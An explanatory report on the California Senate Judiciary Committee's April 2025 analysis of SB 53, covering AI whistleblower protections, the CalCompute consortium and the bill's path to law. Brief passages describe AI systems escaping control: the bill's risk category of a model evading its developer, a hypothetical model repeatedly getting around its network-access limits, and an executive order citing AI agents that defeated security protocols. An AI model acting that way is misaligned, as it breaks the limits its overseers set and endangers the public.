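# The California Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2025 analysis of SB 53

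## What the analysis is and where the bill stood in April 2025

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) is a 12-page analysis of a bill on advanced artificial intelligence by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. Committee staff prepared it for a hearing on 8 April 2025. It covers the bill's 27 March 2025 text, called the "April version" here. The header gives only the author's initials, CK.

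The April version of SB 53 had two parts. One protected employees of the largest AI developers from retaliation when they reported extreme dangers. The other created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for research and public-interest uses of AI. SB 53 later became law as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report with each new release. The analysis does not cover these transparency duties because Wiener added them in July 2025, three months after the hearing.

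The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines a bill analysis as a document that staff prepare before a committee hearing or floor vote. It explains how the bill would change current law and sometimes identifies the main interest groups for and against. The staff of each committee that hears a bill write their own analysis. Plural's bill-tracking page, *SB 53* (2025), lists thirteen analyses of SB 53 from between March and September 2025. The Judiciary Committee's analysis, dated 4 April, was the second and covered the third of ten versions of the bill's text.

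An analysis has no legal force. It can inform senators, who are free to ignore it when they vote on the bill, and supply wording that later staff reuse. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the briefing for the Senate's final vote in September, repeats two paragraphs of the April analysis's case for whistleblower protections almost word for word, but softens the claim that these protections "are crucial" to "can be crucial."

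SB 53 went to the Senate Judiciary Committee because of its provisions on lawsuits. The committee's web page, *Welcome to the Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary*, lists its jurisdiction as bills that amend any of five codes, including the Code of Civil Procedure, and bills on courts, privacy and consumer protection. The April version of SB 53 would have let employees sue a developer that retaliated against them. It would also have moved part of the burden of proof onto the developer and kept court orders in force during an appeal, which is an exception to a default rule in the Code of Civil Procedure.

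CalCompute raised none of those questions, and another committee considered it first. The bill had a double referral, meaning that two policy committees, Governmental Organization and Judiciary, had to approve it. The Governmental Organization staff wrote their own analysis in March, which the news organisation CalMatters reproduces in its bill database (*SB 53*, 2025). They left further discussion of the whistleblower provisions to Judiciary. The header of the Judiciary analysis included "Fiscal: Yes", which meant that the bill still had to go to the Appropriations Committee.

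### SB 1047 and what Wiener kept of it

Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, was much broader and would have directly regulated frontier models, the largest and most powerful AI systems. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, developers would have had to adopt safety and security protocols before training a model, build in a way to shut it down, assess its risks and submit to outside audits. The bill would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee compliance. Newsom noted in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that it would also have placed some duties on companies that supply computing power for training. The bill was meant to prevent harms such as someone manipulating a model to knock out the state's electric grid or help build chemical weapons, examples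 given in ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. He announced a replacement effort the same day. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) lists three people who would help lead the state's work on "responsible guardrails": Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher who had opposed SB 1047; Tino Cuéllar, a member of a National Academy of Sciences committee on computing research; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. Their work became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Newsom convened after the veto, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)*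 (2025). The working group issued a draft report in March 2025 and a final one in June.

When Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, the governor's working group of experts had not finished its work, and the bill was a placeholder. It declared only that the Legislature intended to pass safeguards for frontier models and build the state's capacity to use AI, possibly drawing on the group's findings. The full text replaced the placeholder on 27 February. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), a copy of that text in an online archive of AI laws and policies, already contains both parts in full. In March, the Governmental Organization Committee made two small changes that produced the April version: consortium members would be unpaid apart from expenses, and the consortium would dissolve after delivering its report.

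Both parts, the whistleblower protections and the CalCompute consortium, came from SB 1047. Wiener left out everything that told developers how to build, test or release a model. Bloomberg Law's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025) called the result a slimmed-down version of the failed bill. Some of Wiener's allies thought he had cut too much. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reported that AI safety advocates liked the whistleblower rules but were somewhat disappointed that the reporting and auditing duties of SB 1047 were missing.

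### The order of the document

The analysis opens with a one-paragraph digest of the bill, followed by an executive summary of about a page. The digest starts with CalCompute, as does the bill's subject line ("CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers"). The executive summary reverses that order and starts with whistleblowers, as do the later comments, which fits a committee whose business is civil law.

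Next comes existing law, in four items:

- Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower statute, which protects employees who report violations of law.
- Section 1102.7 of the same code, under which the Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline.
- The Department of Technology's place within the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), and its task of keeping an inventory of the state's high-risk automated decision systems. GovOps was to house the CalCompute consortium.
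- Section 916 of the Code of Civil Procedure, under which an appeal normally suspends enforcement of the trial court's order.

The analysis then summarizes the bill's provisions in seventeen numbered items over roughly three pages, seven on CalCompute and ten on whistleblowers. This summary closely paraphrases the statutory text and is the document's most dependable guide to what the April version required.

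In the comments, on pages 6 to 10, staff argue as well as describe. The comments have separate headings for whistleblower protections, CalCompute and stakeholder positions. Under the last, staff reprint a statement from Wiener and a letter from a coalition that included the bill's sponsors, both in favour. The comments include no argument against the bill. The only criticism of AI regulation in the twelve pages comes from Newsom's veto message on SB 1047, two paragraphs of which staff quote without comment near the end, under "Prior Legislation". Their short description of SB 1047 in that section mentions its CalCompute consortium but omits its whistleblower protections, so a reader of this analysis alone would not learn that both halves of the April version of SB 53 had been in the vetoed bill.

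The other related bill the analysis lists is AB 1405, a 2025 bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that would enrol AI auditors with the state and give some of their employees whistleblower protection. The analysis ends with SB 53's one earlier committee vote.

The analysis proposes no amendments and has no cost estimate, which was the Appropriations Committee's job. Staff explained little about the technology and used the term "foundation model" (an AI model trained on broad data and usable for many tasks) without defining it. The Governmental Organization Committee's March analysis is the better introduction to the technology, with several paragraphs on what frontier models and computing clusters are.

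### Supporters, the consent calendar and the vote

In California, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside groups that bring it forward with a legislator, who is its "author". SB 53 had three sponsors: Encode, a youth-founded group that campaigns on AI policy; the Secure AI Project, which works on laws against severe AI harms; and Economic Security California Action, an economic-justice group. The analysis lists sixteen supporters, including the sponsors. Several come from AI safety research, among them Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley. The list also includes Oakland Privacy and Porn Free Colorado. The analysis lists none of the large AI developers as supporters or opponents.

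Under "Opposition" staff wrote "None received", while the executive summary has the slightly narrower "No timely opposition". The committee's deadline for letters is noon on the Tuesday before a hearing, in this case 1 April, and later letters may not make it into the analysis. A late letter is unlikely to explain the lack of recorded opposition, since the March analysis had recorded none either. Opposition appeared once the bill imposed public reporting duties on developers. By 9 September the Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed eight opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet.

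Because nobody opposed the bill, it went on the committee's consent calendar, a list of uncontested bills that members pass together. CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2025), shows the chair, Senator Thomas Umberg, reading out eight such bills at the start, including SB 53 as file item 17. Senator John Laird later moved to approve the whole list. The first roll call was 9–0, and Umberg left the vote open for absent members.

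No one mentions what SB 53 would do in either of those moments. CalMatters' page for the bill lists the hearings where legislators discussed it, including the Governmental Organization hearing but not the Judiciary hearing. As far as these records show, the Judiciary Committee passed SB 53 without debate.

The final count was 13–0, with every member voting aye. Wiener sat on the committee and voted for his own bill, as did two Republicans, the vice chair Roger Niello and Suzette Valladares. The "13 to 0" printed in the analysis is the Governmental Organization Committee's vote of 25 March, since Judiciary had not yet voted when CK wrote. Four senators belonged to both committees and voted for the bill in each: Valladares, Angelique Ashby, Aisha Wahab and Akilah Weber Pierson. Judiciary voted on eight bills at once, so the unanimous result is weak evidence of what any senator thought about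 whistleblowers at AI companies.

The committee also recommended the bill for the consent calendar at later stages. According to *Bills on Consent in the California Legislature* (Micheli, 2025), a bill must have a unanimous committee vote, no opposition at the hearing and a request from its author to be recommended for consent. Bills on that calendar cannot be debated. The recommendation had no effect for SB 53. The Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file, a holding list for bills that would cost the state money, and the full Senate later took it up in the ordinary way.

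### From introduction to signature

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists the bill's dates and votes. No legislator voted against SB 53 until 29 August, more than seven weeks after amendments added the transparency duties. Newsom signed it exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047.

| Date (2025) | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Wiener introduces SB 53 as a statement of intent | |
| 27 February | Wiener substitutes the two-part text | |
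| 25 March | Senate Governmental Organization Committee approves it with two small amendments | 13–0 |
| 27 March | The amended text, the April version, appears | |
| 8 April | Senate Judiciary Committee approves it on consent | 13–0 |
| 23 May | Senate Appropriations Committee approves it with amendments | 6–0 |
| 28 May | Senate passes it | 37–0 |
| 1 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee approves it | 12–0 |
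| 8 July | Wiener's amendments add the transparency duties | |
| 16 July | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee approves it | 9–0 in the bill history, 10–0 in the roll call |
| 29 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it with amendments | 11–1 |
| 5 September | Final amendments on the Assembly floor | |
| 11 September | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee approves the final text | 12–1 |
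| 12 September | Assembly passes it | 59–7 |
| 13 September | Senate agrees to the Assembly's amendments | 29–8 |
| 29 September | Newsom signs it, as Chapter 138 of the Statutes of 2025 | |

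## The whistleblower protections

The Senate Judiciary Committee staff opened their comments with the whistleblower half of the bill. They argued that foundation models are too complex for most government bodies to evaluate without inside information, so the people who build a model may be the only ones who can recognise that it is dangerous. They added that AI development had no comprehensive regulation, so there were few other checks on a company until harm had occurred. Staff called whistleblowers "the last line of defense" when companies put growth or profit above public welfare.

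The argument is plausible, but staff gave no evidence for it. The whistleblower comments cite no source and describe no case of an AI company silencing or punishing an employee. Staff also did not explain why California's existing whistleblower law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, was inadequate. They summarised it on page 2 and did not return to it.

### The gap in Section 1102.5

Section 1102.5 protects employees who report to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over them, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5*. The report has to be about lawbreaking, but an employee with good grounds keeps the protection even if the company turns out to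 have broken no law. According to Cal State San Bernardino's workplace notice *Whistleblower Protection Act*, an employer that retaliates may have to reinstate the employee.

The bill's sponsors described a gap in whistleblower protections in their letter, which staff reprinted. They wrote that in older industries, a safety hazard probably violates some existing rule, so the law protects whoever reports it. AI companies had few such rules to violate, so an employee could discover that a model would help someone build a biological weapon, tell the Attorney General and lose her job without the company breaking any law. The sponsors wanted to extend "essentially the same protections" to reports of catastrophic dangers, whether or not those dangers involved a violation of law.

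They also complained that AI companies commonly use non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements that forbid nearly every disclosure the law does not expressly protect. The letter gave no example, but William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate hearing in September 2024 that employees who refused to sign such an agreement would lose all their equity in the company. The San Francisco Public Press recounts his testimony in a December 2025 investigation of SB 53.

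No counterargument came until September, when the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wrote that existing law was enough, in a letter reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Their examples are weak. One, Section 6310 of the Labor Code, covers unsafe working conditions by their description, whereas the sponsors were worried about danger to the public. Another, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, is a federal law mainly about corporate fraud. The groups also conceded the gap the sponsors had described when they wrote that whistleblower laws are "intentionally tied to actions that are illegal".

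Their better point was that a company cannot easily tell in advance which complaints a court will treat as protected. An employer can look up what is illegal, but researchers disagree about which experiments are dangerous. Any law that covers legal but dangerous conduct has this problem. The April version dealt with it by setting a very high threshold for danger.

### Who could report what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in its 27 March text, applied only to a "developer", meaning anyone who had trained at least one foundation model using computing power worth at least $100 million at market cloud prices. A company partway through its first such training run was not yet a developer. Once it qualified, its employees could report dangers from any of its foundation models, including those that cost less to train.

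The analysis does not explain who counted as an "employee", although the bill's definition was unusually broad. It covered everyone on a wage or salary, corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who helped assess or manage risk. The passage on contractors and advisers was poorly drafted. It referred to "critical harm" from "covered models", terms from SB 1047 that SB 53 did not define. It also defined a contractor as a firm, its managing officer, and any managers whom the Labor Commissioner had found responsible for wilfully violating the chapter. That wording suits a rule about whom to punish, so a freelance tester hired to probe a model for dangerous behaviour could not have been sure of protection.

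An employee could report either that the developer's activities posed a "critical risk" or that the developer had made false or misleading statements about how it managed such risks. A critical risk was a foreseeable and material risk that a foundation model would kill or seriously injure over 100 people, or cause damage above $1 billion, by one of four routes:

- the creation and release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
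- a cyberattack
- conduct by the model itself, with limited human intervention, that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it
- the model evading the control of its developer or user

As under Section 1102.5, the employee needed only reasonable cause to believe that the danger existed. The protections applied even if no one had died, and the employee did not have to prove that anyone would.

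The bill protected reports to the Attorney General (including through the state's whistleblower hotline), to federal authorities, and to colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. This list was shorter than the one in Section 1102.5, which covers any government agency and the employee's own manager. Reports to journalists had no protection. The bill also gave the Attorney General no new power to act on what an employee reported, so if the reported danger was legal, the state might have no way to stop it.

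Developers had to tell employees about these rights, either with a workplace notice or in writing once a year. They also had to run an internal channel for anonymous reports of critical risks and give whoever made a report monthly updates on the investigation. Every quarter, they had to share reports and responses with officers and directors, except anyone the report accused. The sponsors noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal reporting processes.

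An employee needed only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but the ban on retaliation required reasonable cause, a stricter test. Someone who sincerely reported a danger on weak evidence could have been left unprotected by the ban if their identity came out.

### How a lawsuit would work

An employee who sued for retaliation would first have to show, by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), that their report was a contributing factor in the dismissal or other punishment, though not necessarily the main one. The developer would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

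Suppose a company fires an engineer a month after she reports a danger, and says it did so because she missed deadlines. If her report probably played some part in the firing, the company loses the case unless it can show convincingly that it would have fired her for the deadlines alone.

Staff wrote that the bill "alters the relevant burdens". That is true compared with most civil suits, in which the plaintiff has to prove the whole case. But California whistleblowers already had this advantage, and the bill extended it to a new kind of report. Justice Kruger explained in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*, a 2022 California Supreme Court decision, that the Labor Code has prescribed the same two steps for Section 1102.5 claims since 2003.

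An employee could also ask for a temporary injunction, for example to get her job back while the case continued. She would need to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation had occurred, and the judge would have to consider whether her treatment might discourage colleagues from speaking up. The injunction would stay in force during an appeal, but it would not prevent the developer from disciplining her for unrelated conduct. A successful plaintiff could recover attorney's fees, though the bill set no fine for retaliation.

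All these rules survived into the Act, though for fewer people.

### What changed between April and the Act

The April version did not clearly solve the contract problem. It barred any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevented a protected report but did not mention contracts, which the sponsors had complained about. A court might have treated a standard non-disclosure agreement as a policy, or a lawsuit to enforce one as retaliation, but an employee deciding whether to speak could not count on either. Staff described the ban and reprinted the letter a few pages later without pointing out the mismatch. The enacted text, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), adds the word "contract" and separately bars contracts that stop covered employees from making reports protected under Section 1102.5.

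| | April version | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Have trained a foundation model with at least $100 million of computing power | Have trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations |
| People covered | All employees and corporate officers, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on risk | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
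| What they may report | A critical risk, or false or misleading statements about managing it | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act's transparency chapter |
| Casualty threshold | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident |
| Contracts that block reports | Not mentioned | Barred |
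| Anonymous internal channel | Every developer | Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million |

"Catastrophic risk" is in some ways broader than the "critical risk" it replaced. The casualty threshold is lower, and a model only has to "materially contribute" to the harm, whereas the April version required that the harm result from it. Other changes narrow the term. The April version counted any cyberattack on the required scale, but the Act covers only those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The Act also shortens the list of crimes to murder, assault, extortion and theft, and it excludes lawful federal government activity and dangers from information that is already public in a similar form.

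The Act adds a right to report violations of its own requirements. The April version imposed no safety or transparency duties on developers, so employees had no breaches of such duties to report. The Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and any covered employee may report a breach without arguing that it could kill fifty people.

### A hypothetical case

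A hypothetical engineer maintains the computing cluster at a large AI developer and has no role in safety. She sees in the logs that an unreleased model has repeatedly got around the limits on its network access. She concludes that it could escape the company's control and cause billions of dollars in damage. She tells the Attorney General, and the company fires her.

If Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code were the only law, an employee punished for reporting that her company was building a model that might evade control would probably lose a retaliation case. The section would protect her only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the company was violating a law, and building such a model was not in itself illegal.

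The April version would probably have protected her. She was an employee, her job title did not matter, and evading control was one of the four routes to harm that the bill covered. The company could still have disputed whether her logs gave her reasonable cause to expect harm on that scale.

Her position under the Act depends on her job description and the company's safety framework. The new protections cover her only if she is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. She could argue that keeping the cluster secure is part of that work, and courts are instructed to construe the Act liberally, but the company would have a good counterargument. If she is not a covered employee, Section 1107.1(j) of the Labor Code preserves her rights under Section 1102.5, including the right to report violations of the Act. If the company had committed in its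 framework to isolating any model that behaved this way and did not do so, it would have violated the Act, and Section 1102.5 would protect her for reporting it. If the framework did not cover the matter and no other law applied, she would have no more protection than before SB 53.

Most employees of AI companies are in her position. The Act protects them more than the old law did, but how much more depends partly on what their employers chose to promise.

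### The dispute over the September narrowing

Most of the narrowing came late, in the amendments of 5 September. An earlier analysis published by the California Legislature described the bill as protecting "employees and contractors" of large developers, but the amendments removed contractors. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that this left outside auditors and red-teamers, who test models by attacking them, without protection. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the amendments also restricted the protections to employees in safety roles.

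Legislators barely discussed the change. In the transcript of the 11 September hearing, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), nobody mentions contractors or that the protections were limited to safety staff. Wiener told members that someone at an AI lab who saw a danger should be able to speak "without fearing retribution from their employer", but by then the bill's protections no longer covered most people at a lab.

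When the San Francisco Public Press later asked Wiener why the late amendments were made, he said he could not recall the details, and his office would not name the people involved. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the sponsors, gave a partial explanation at the hearing, where he testified that the final amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders.

Two groups that had supported earlier drafts told the newspaper they regretted the result. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, called the narrower scope concerning and said the broadest definition always gives the most protection. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said her group had wanted "fairly broad and fairly standard" protections. The Assembly committee still listed both groups as supporters on 11 September, though its staff cautioned that some groups might not have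 had time to update their positions.

Encode defended the narrowing. Sunny Gandhi, its vice president of political affairs, said that if too many people had these protections, more of them would use them unfairly against companies. He also said Encode took seriously the developers' concern for their trade secrets. But the protections covered only reports to government authorities and people inside the company, and the Act exempts these reports from California's public records law. Neither version protected leaks to the press. In their April letter, the sponsors had argued that "AI researchers and engineers" would probably be the first to know of a danger. The narrowing conflicts with that argument because many of those engineers do not work on safety.

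The Act protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk before any harm has happened, contrary to the newspaper's most serious charge, which is that it mostly protects them only afterward. The newspaper counted four kinds of "critical safety incident" and reported that three of them require an injury or death to have occurred already. But Section 1107 of the Labor Code uses that term to help define who is a covered employee, namely someone whose job is to manage the risk of such incidents, and not to limit what that person may report. The test for reports, in Section 1107.1, covers a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which by definition concerns harm that has not yet happened. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) likewise describes the test as reasonable cause to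 believe that the information reveals such a risk or a violation of the law. Wiener was right when he told the newspaper that he thought the Act protected reports made "before or after" harm.

Rosenberg also complains that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a model would do. This overstates the burden, because the Act requires reasonable cause, not proof. But she has a point about scale, because a covered employee who expects a model to kill ten people has no protection under the new test unless the company has also violated the Act or some other law.

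The San Francisco Public Press makes a stronger case when it compares the Act with other safety laws. It found that federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways protect contractors as well as employees and cover reports of safety hazards that break no law. California's health care law also protects people who report unsafe but legal conditions. These precedents weaken both Wiener's description of the Act as "a very bold new step" and the business groups' objection that AI would be the only industry with special treatment.

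From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on the disclosures the office has reviewed. No official figures on how often employees use the protections are due before then.

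## CalCompute

The other half of the April version concerned the cost of studying AI. Large models need huge numbers of specialised chips, called GPUs, which universities struggle to afford. The bill proposed planning a public GPU cluster called CalCompute.

### The evidence that universities were falling behind

Senate Judiciary Committee staff wrote that researchers, universities and public-interest groups had a shrinking role in AI development. Their evidence came from a single Washington Post article of March 2024, *Silicon Valley is pricing academics out of AI research*, by Naomi Nix, Cat Zakrzewski and Gerrit De Vynck. Staff quoted it for about a page, and it has the document's only footnote. They relied on these figures:

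- Meta aimed to buy 350,000 GPUs, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68.
- In 2022, technology companies produced 32 significant machine learning models and academics produced three. As recently as 2014, most breakthroughs had come from universities.
- Nearly 70% of people with PhDs in AI ended up in private industry, compared with 21% two decades earlier.

The chip comparison is lopsided because it sets the purchasing plans of an entire company, which also needs chips to run its products, against the equipment of one research group. The count of models is better evidence because it compares whole sectors, although universities also do AI research that produces no major model. The PhD figures partly reflect pay. The reporters wrote that companies attracted would-be professors with high salaries and interesting problems, and a public cluster could help universities offer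 interesting problems but not high salaries.

The article also argues that academics who need a company's chips and data may shape their research to suit it. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford told the Post that industry develops technology for profit, while public-sector AI aims at "creating public goods". The possible influence on research is a stronger reason for public ownership than the article's numbers, because it would remain even if companies lent academics all the chips they wanted. Staff quoted the passage but did not develop the point.

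In September 2025, Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, gave legislators a newer comparison. According to CalMatters' transcript, she testified that Stanford had 300 of the chips needed to develop large models and Microsoft had 1.8 million, but she gave no source. Her figures imply a ratio of 6,000 to one, compared with roughly 5,000 to one in the Post's example. The two comparisons measure different things, so they can't show whether the gap grew.

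Some California colleges have since started setting up their own data centres and designing alternatives to ChatGPT, according to *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (Echelman, 2026). The University of California (UC) and the community colleges were both discussing expansion while continuing to work with commercial providers.

### A plan for a cluster

SB 53 did not order anyone to build CalCompute. It created a consortium of 14 unpaid members within GovOps to design it. GovOps would send the consortium's report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027, and the consortium would then dissolve. The report had to contain seven elements:

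- a survey of California's existing public, private and nonprofit cloud computing infrastructure
- the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, with possible sources of money
- a governance structure
- rules for use, including a process for choosing users and projects
- an analysis of the state's technology workforce and fair ways to strengthen it
- details of any proposed partnerships or contracts with companies and other nongovernmental bodies
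- ways to give priority to existing public-sector workers in setting up and running the cluster

The bill required CalCompute to include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and staff to run it and train its users. The phrase "fully owned and hosted" seems to rule out merely giving researchers credits to spend with a commercial cloud provider. The consortium also had to make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within UC, which could accept private donations for it.

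These provisions changed little before the Act passed. Counsel Stack's copy of Section 11546.8 of the Government Code, as enacted, has the same requirements for the platform and the same preference for UC. The main difference is who appoints the members. In the April version, GovOps chose eight, the Speaker of the Assembly three and the President pro Tempore of the Senate three. The Act gives the Senate's three appointments to its Rules Committee. The President pro Tempore chairs that committee, so the practical effect is probably small.

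According to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project and nominates people for the consortium, the Act has the Secretary of GovOps appoint eight consortium members, four representing universities and national laboratories and four technical experts. The Speaker appoints three representatives of labour organisations, and the Rules Committee appoints three people from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates.

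The CalCompute provisions would take effect only if the Legislature appropriated money for them, in a budget act or another measure. Signing the bill would add the section to the state's codes, but GovOps would not have to do anything until then. Judiciary staff included this condition in their numbered summary of the bill but not in the executive summary or their comments on CalCompute. A senator who read only the executive summary and those comments would have thought that passing SB 53 was enough to start the work.

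### Cost, size and users

Staff wrote that the bill "seeks to address" the resource gap by establishing the consortium. They did not discuss how large a cluster would have to be to make a difference, what it would cost, or whether owning chips would be cheaper than renting them. Staff had no figures to report because the bill left decisions about cost and access to the consortium. They could still have told senators that these questions were unresolved.

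The analysis mentions neither the precedent nor the official support for CalCompute that Olle cited in her September testimony. The precedent was Empire AI, New York's public computing project, which she said was about a year and a half old and had more than 200 researchers. She also said CalCompute had been the top recommendation in a fall 2024 report on AI by the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body.

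The first public cost estimate in the bill's later analyses covers only the plan. In August 2025, GovOps estimated that the consortium and its report would cost $2.5 million, for expert contractors, infrastructure planning and staff, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). GovOps could not break the figure down, and it expected to use contract workers because the deadline was close. Committee staff gave a wider range, from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions. Members' expenses, which GovOps had left out, might add up to the low tens of thousands.

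Committee staff wrote only that the cluster itself might cost UC an "unknown but potentially significant amount", which donations could partly offset. Legislators therefore voted for the Act without any estimate of what CalCompute would cost to build or run.

They also had different users in mind. The Judiciary analysis argued for giving access to academics and public-interest bodies. At the September hearing, Wiener spoke of "small innovators" who could not afford computing power. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, called CalCompute "the one piece that we should all agree on" and hoped it would increase competition in the AI market. A cluster for start-ups would need different rules from one for university research. Start-ups might want to keep their results secret, for example, and the state would have to decide whether to charge them. Because the bill deferred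 the choice, supporters of each version could vote for it.

### The missing appropriation

Agreement on CalCompute did not lead to funding. At a budget hearing on 21 May 2026, eight months after Newsom signed the Act, Senator Christopher Cabaldon asked GovOps about its progress. Justin Howard, a deputy secretary at the agency, answered that it had received no appropriation and had done nothing beyond preliminary talks about possible members (CalMatters, *Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Subcommittee No. 4*, 2026).

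Cabaldon replied that GovOps had no appropriation "because you didn't ask for one". He added that Newsom had just celebrated SB 53 on a podcast as one of the state's leading achievements on AI. Kayla Landman of the Department of Finance said the administration was not proposing any money because of the state's finances and the "discretionary nature of the consortium". She offered to discuss it if the Legislature considered it a priority.

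The state's finances cannot fully explain why CalCompute was left out. Cabaldon noted that the same budget proposal contained $20 million for a governor's legacy fund, which no law required. That amount is eight times GovOps's estimate for the consortium. Howard said other agencies were carrying out their parts of SB 53 because those parts were mandatory. The appropriation condition that had made CalCompute easy to vote for in 2025 also made it easy to leave out in 2026.

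Later in the hearing, the Department of Technology asked for $1 million to expand Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees. Cabaldon supported the request but asked who owned the computers. Chaeny Emanavin, the state's deputy chief technology officer, said Poppy ran in an environment that the state controlled but a commercial vendor hosted. He hoped to make more use of the state's own data centre later. Samantha Gordon of the advocacy group TechEquity then urged the subcommittee to find the "small amount of funding" for the consortium. She also cited, without naming a source, estimates that each dollar put into New York's project returned five to the state's economy.

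### A consortium outside the statute

A group of volunteers went ahead with CalCompute after the budget left it out. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reports that an independent organisation already working with GovOps formed the 2026 CalCompute Consortium. "GovOps gave us their blessing and we moved forward," its director, Daniel Romo, told the news site.

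The volunteers are probably the UC CalCompute Coalition or an offshoot of it, since the two use the same website name. In the spring, the coalition wrote on its site that the consortium "cannot be constituted" without an appropriation. That was correct for the consortium in the Act, but Romo directs a different body with a similar name.

| | Consortium in the Act | 2026 CalCompute Consortium |
|---|---|---|
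| Who forms it | GovOps, the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee | An independent group, with GovOps's approval |
| Members | 14, including three from labour organisations and three from stakeholder groups | Researchers from seven California universities, and other organisations such as Empire AI |
| Legal basis | Section 11546.8, once the Legislature appropriates money | None in the Act |
| Report | GovOps must submit it to the Legislature, with all seven elements | The group's own, expected by 1 January 2027 |
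| Afterwards | Dissolves | Hopes to keep its map of computing resources up to date |

Even with GovOps's approval, the volunteers are not the statutory body, because nobody with appointing power under the Act chose them and they did not have to reserve seats for unions or consumer advocates. Legislators may find their report useful, but it would not by itself satisfy the Act. The register of required reports, State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, lists the framework as due from GovOps on 1 January 2027, but that duty is also in the section that needs an appropriation.

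Romo told StateScoop that the report would show which agencies, universities and communities have computing capacity, who still needs it and how they could share it. The group is also assessing workforce programmes. Together, these would cover the infrastructure survey and some of the work on jobs and access. It is harder to work out what a new cluster would cost and who would govern it. The coalition says it is researching all seven elements, but it also campaigns for the project, so its cost estimates will need independent checking.

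### GovOps's proposal of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, GovOps recommended establishing CalCompute, six months after telling senators that it had no resources even to plan it. The recommendation is in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that followed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Newsom issued the order in September, citing AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products.

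According to StateScoop, GovOps wants a publicly owned and operated cluster on which independent researchers could test advanced AI systems, evaluate safety measures and look for security risks. The April analysis had presented CalCompute mainly as a way to help universities catch up with industry. GovOps now presents it as part of the state's oversight of that industry. Wiener had already hinted at this use in his statement for the April analysis, writing that the cluster would conduct research into the safe deployment of large models.

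Computing power would solve only part of that problem. Researchers could run models on the cluster if the developers had published the weights, the numerical values that make a model work. They would still need the developer's cooperation, or a law requiring it, to test a model whose weights are secret.

GovOps also proposed funding the cluster through a surcharge on the fees AI developers pay to independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess models for safety. CalCompute would then not have to compete for general state funds, as it did unsuccessfully in May. But the income would depend on how much verification developers buy, and the market does not yet exist in its planned form. A 2026 law, SB 813, gives GovOps until 1 January 2028 to certify the verifiers, according to The Next Web (2026). GovOps also recommends making verification compulsory, which would make this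 income steadier.

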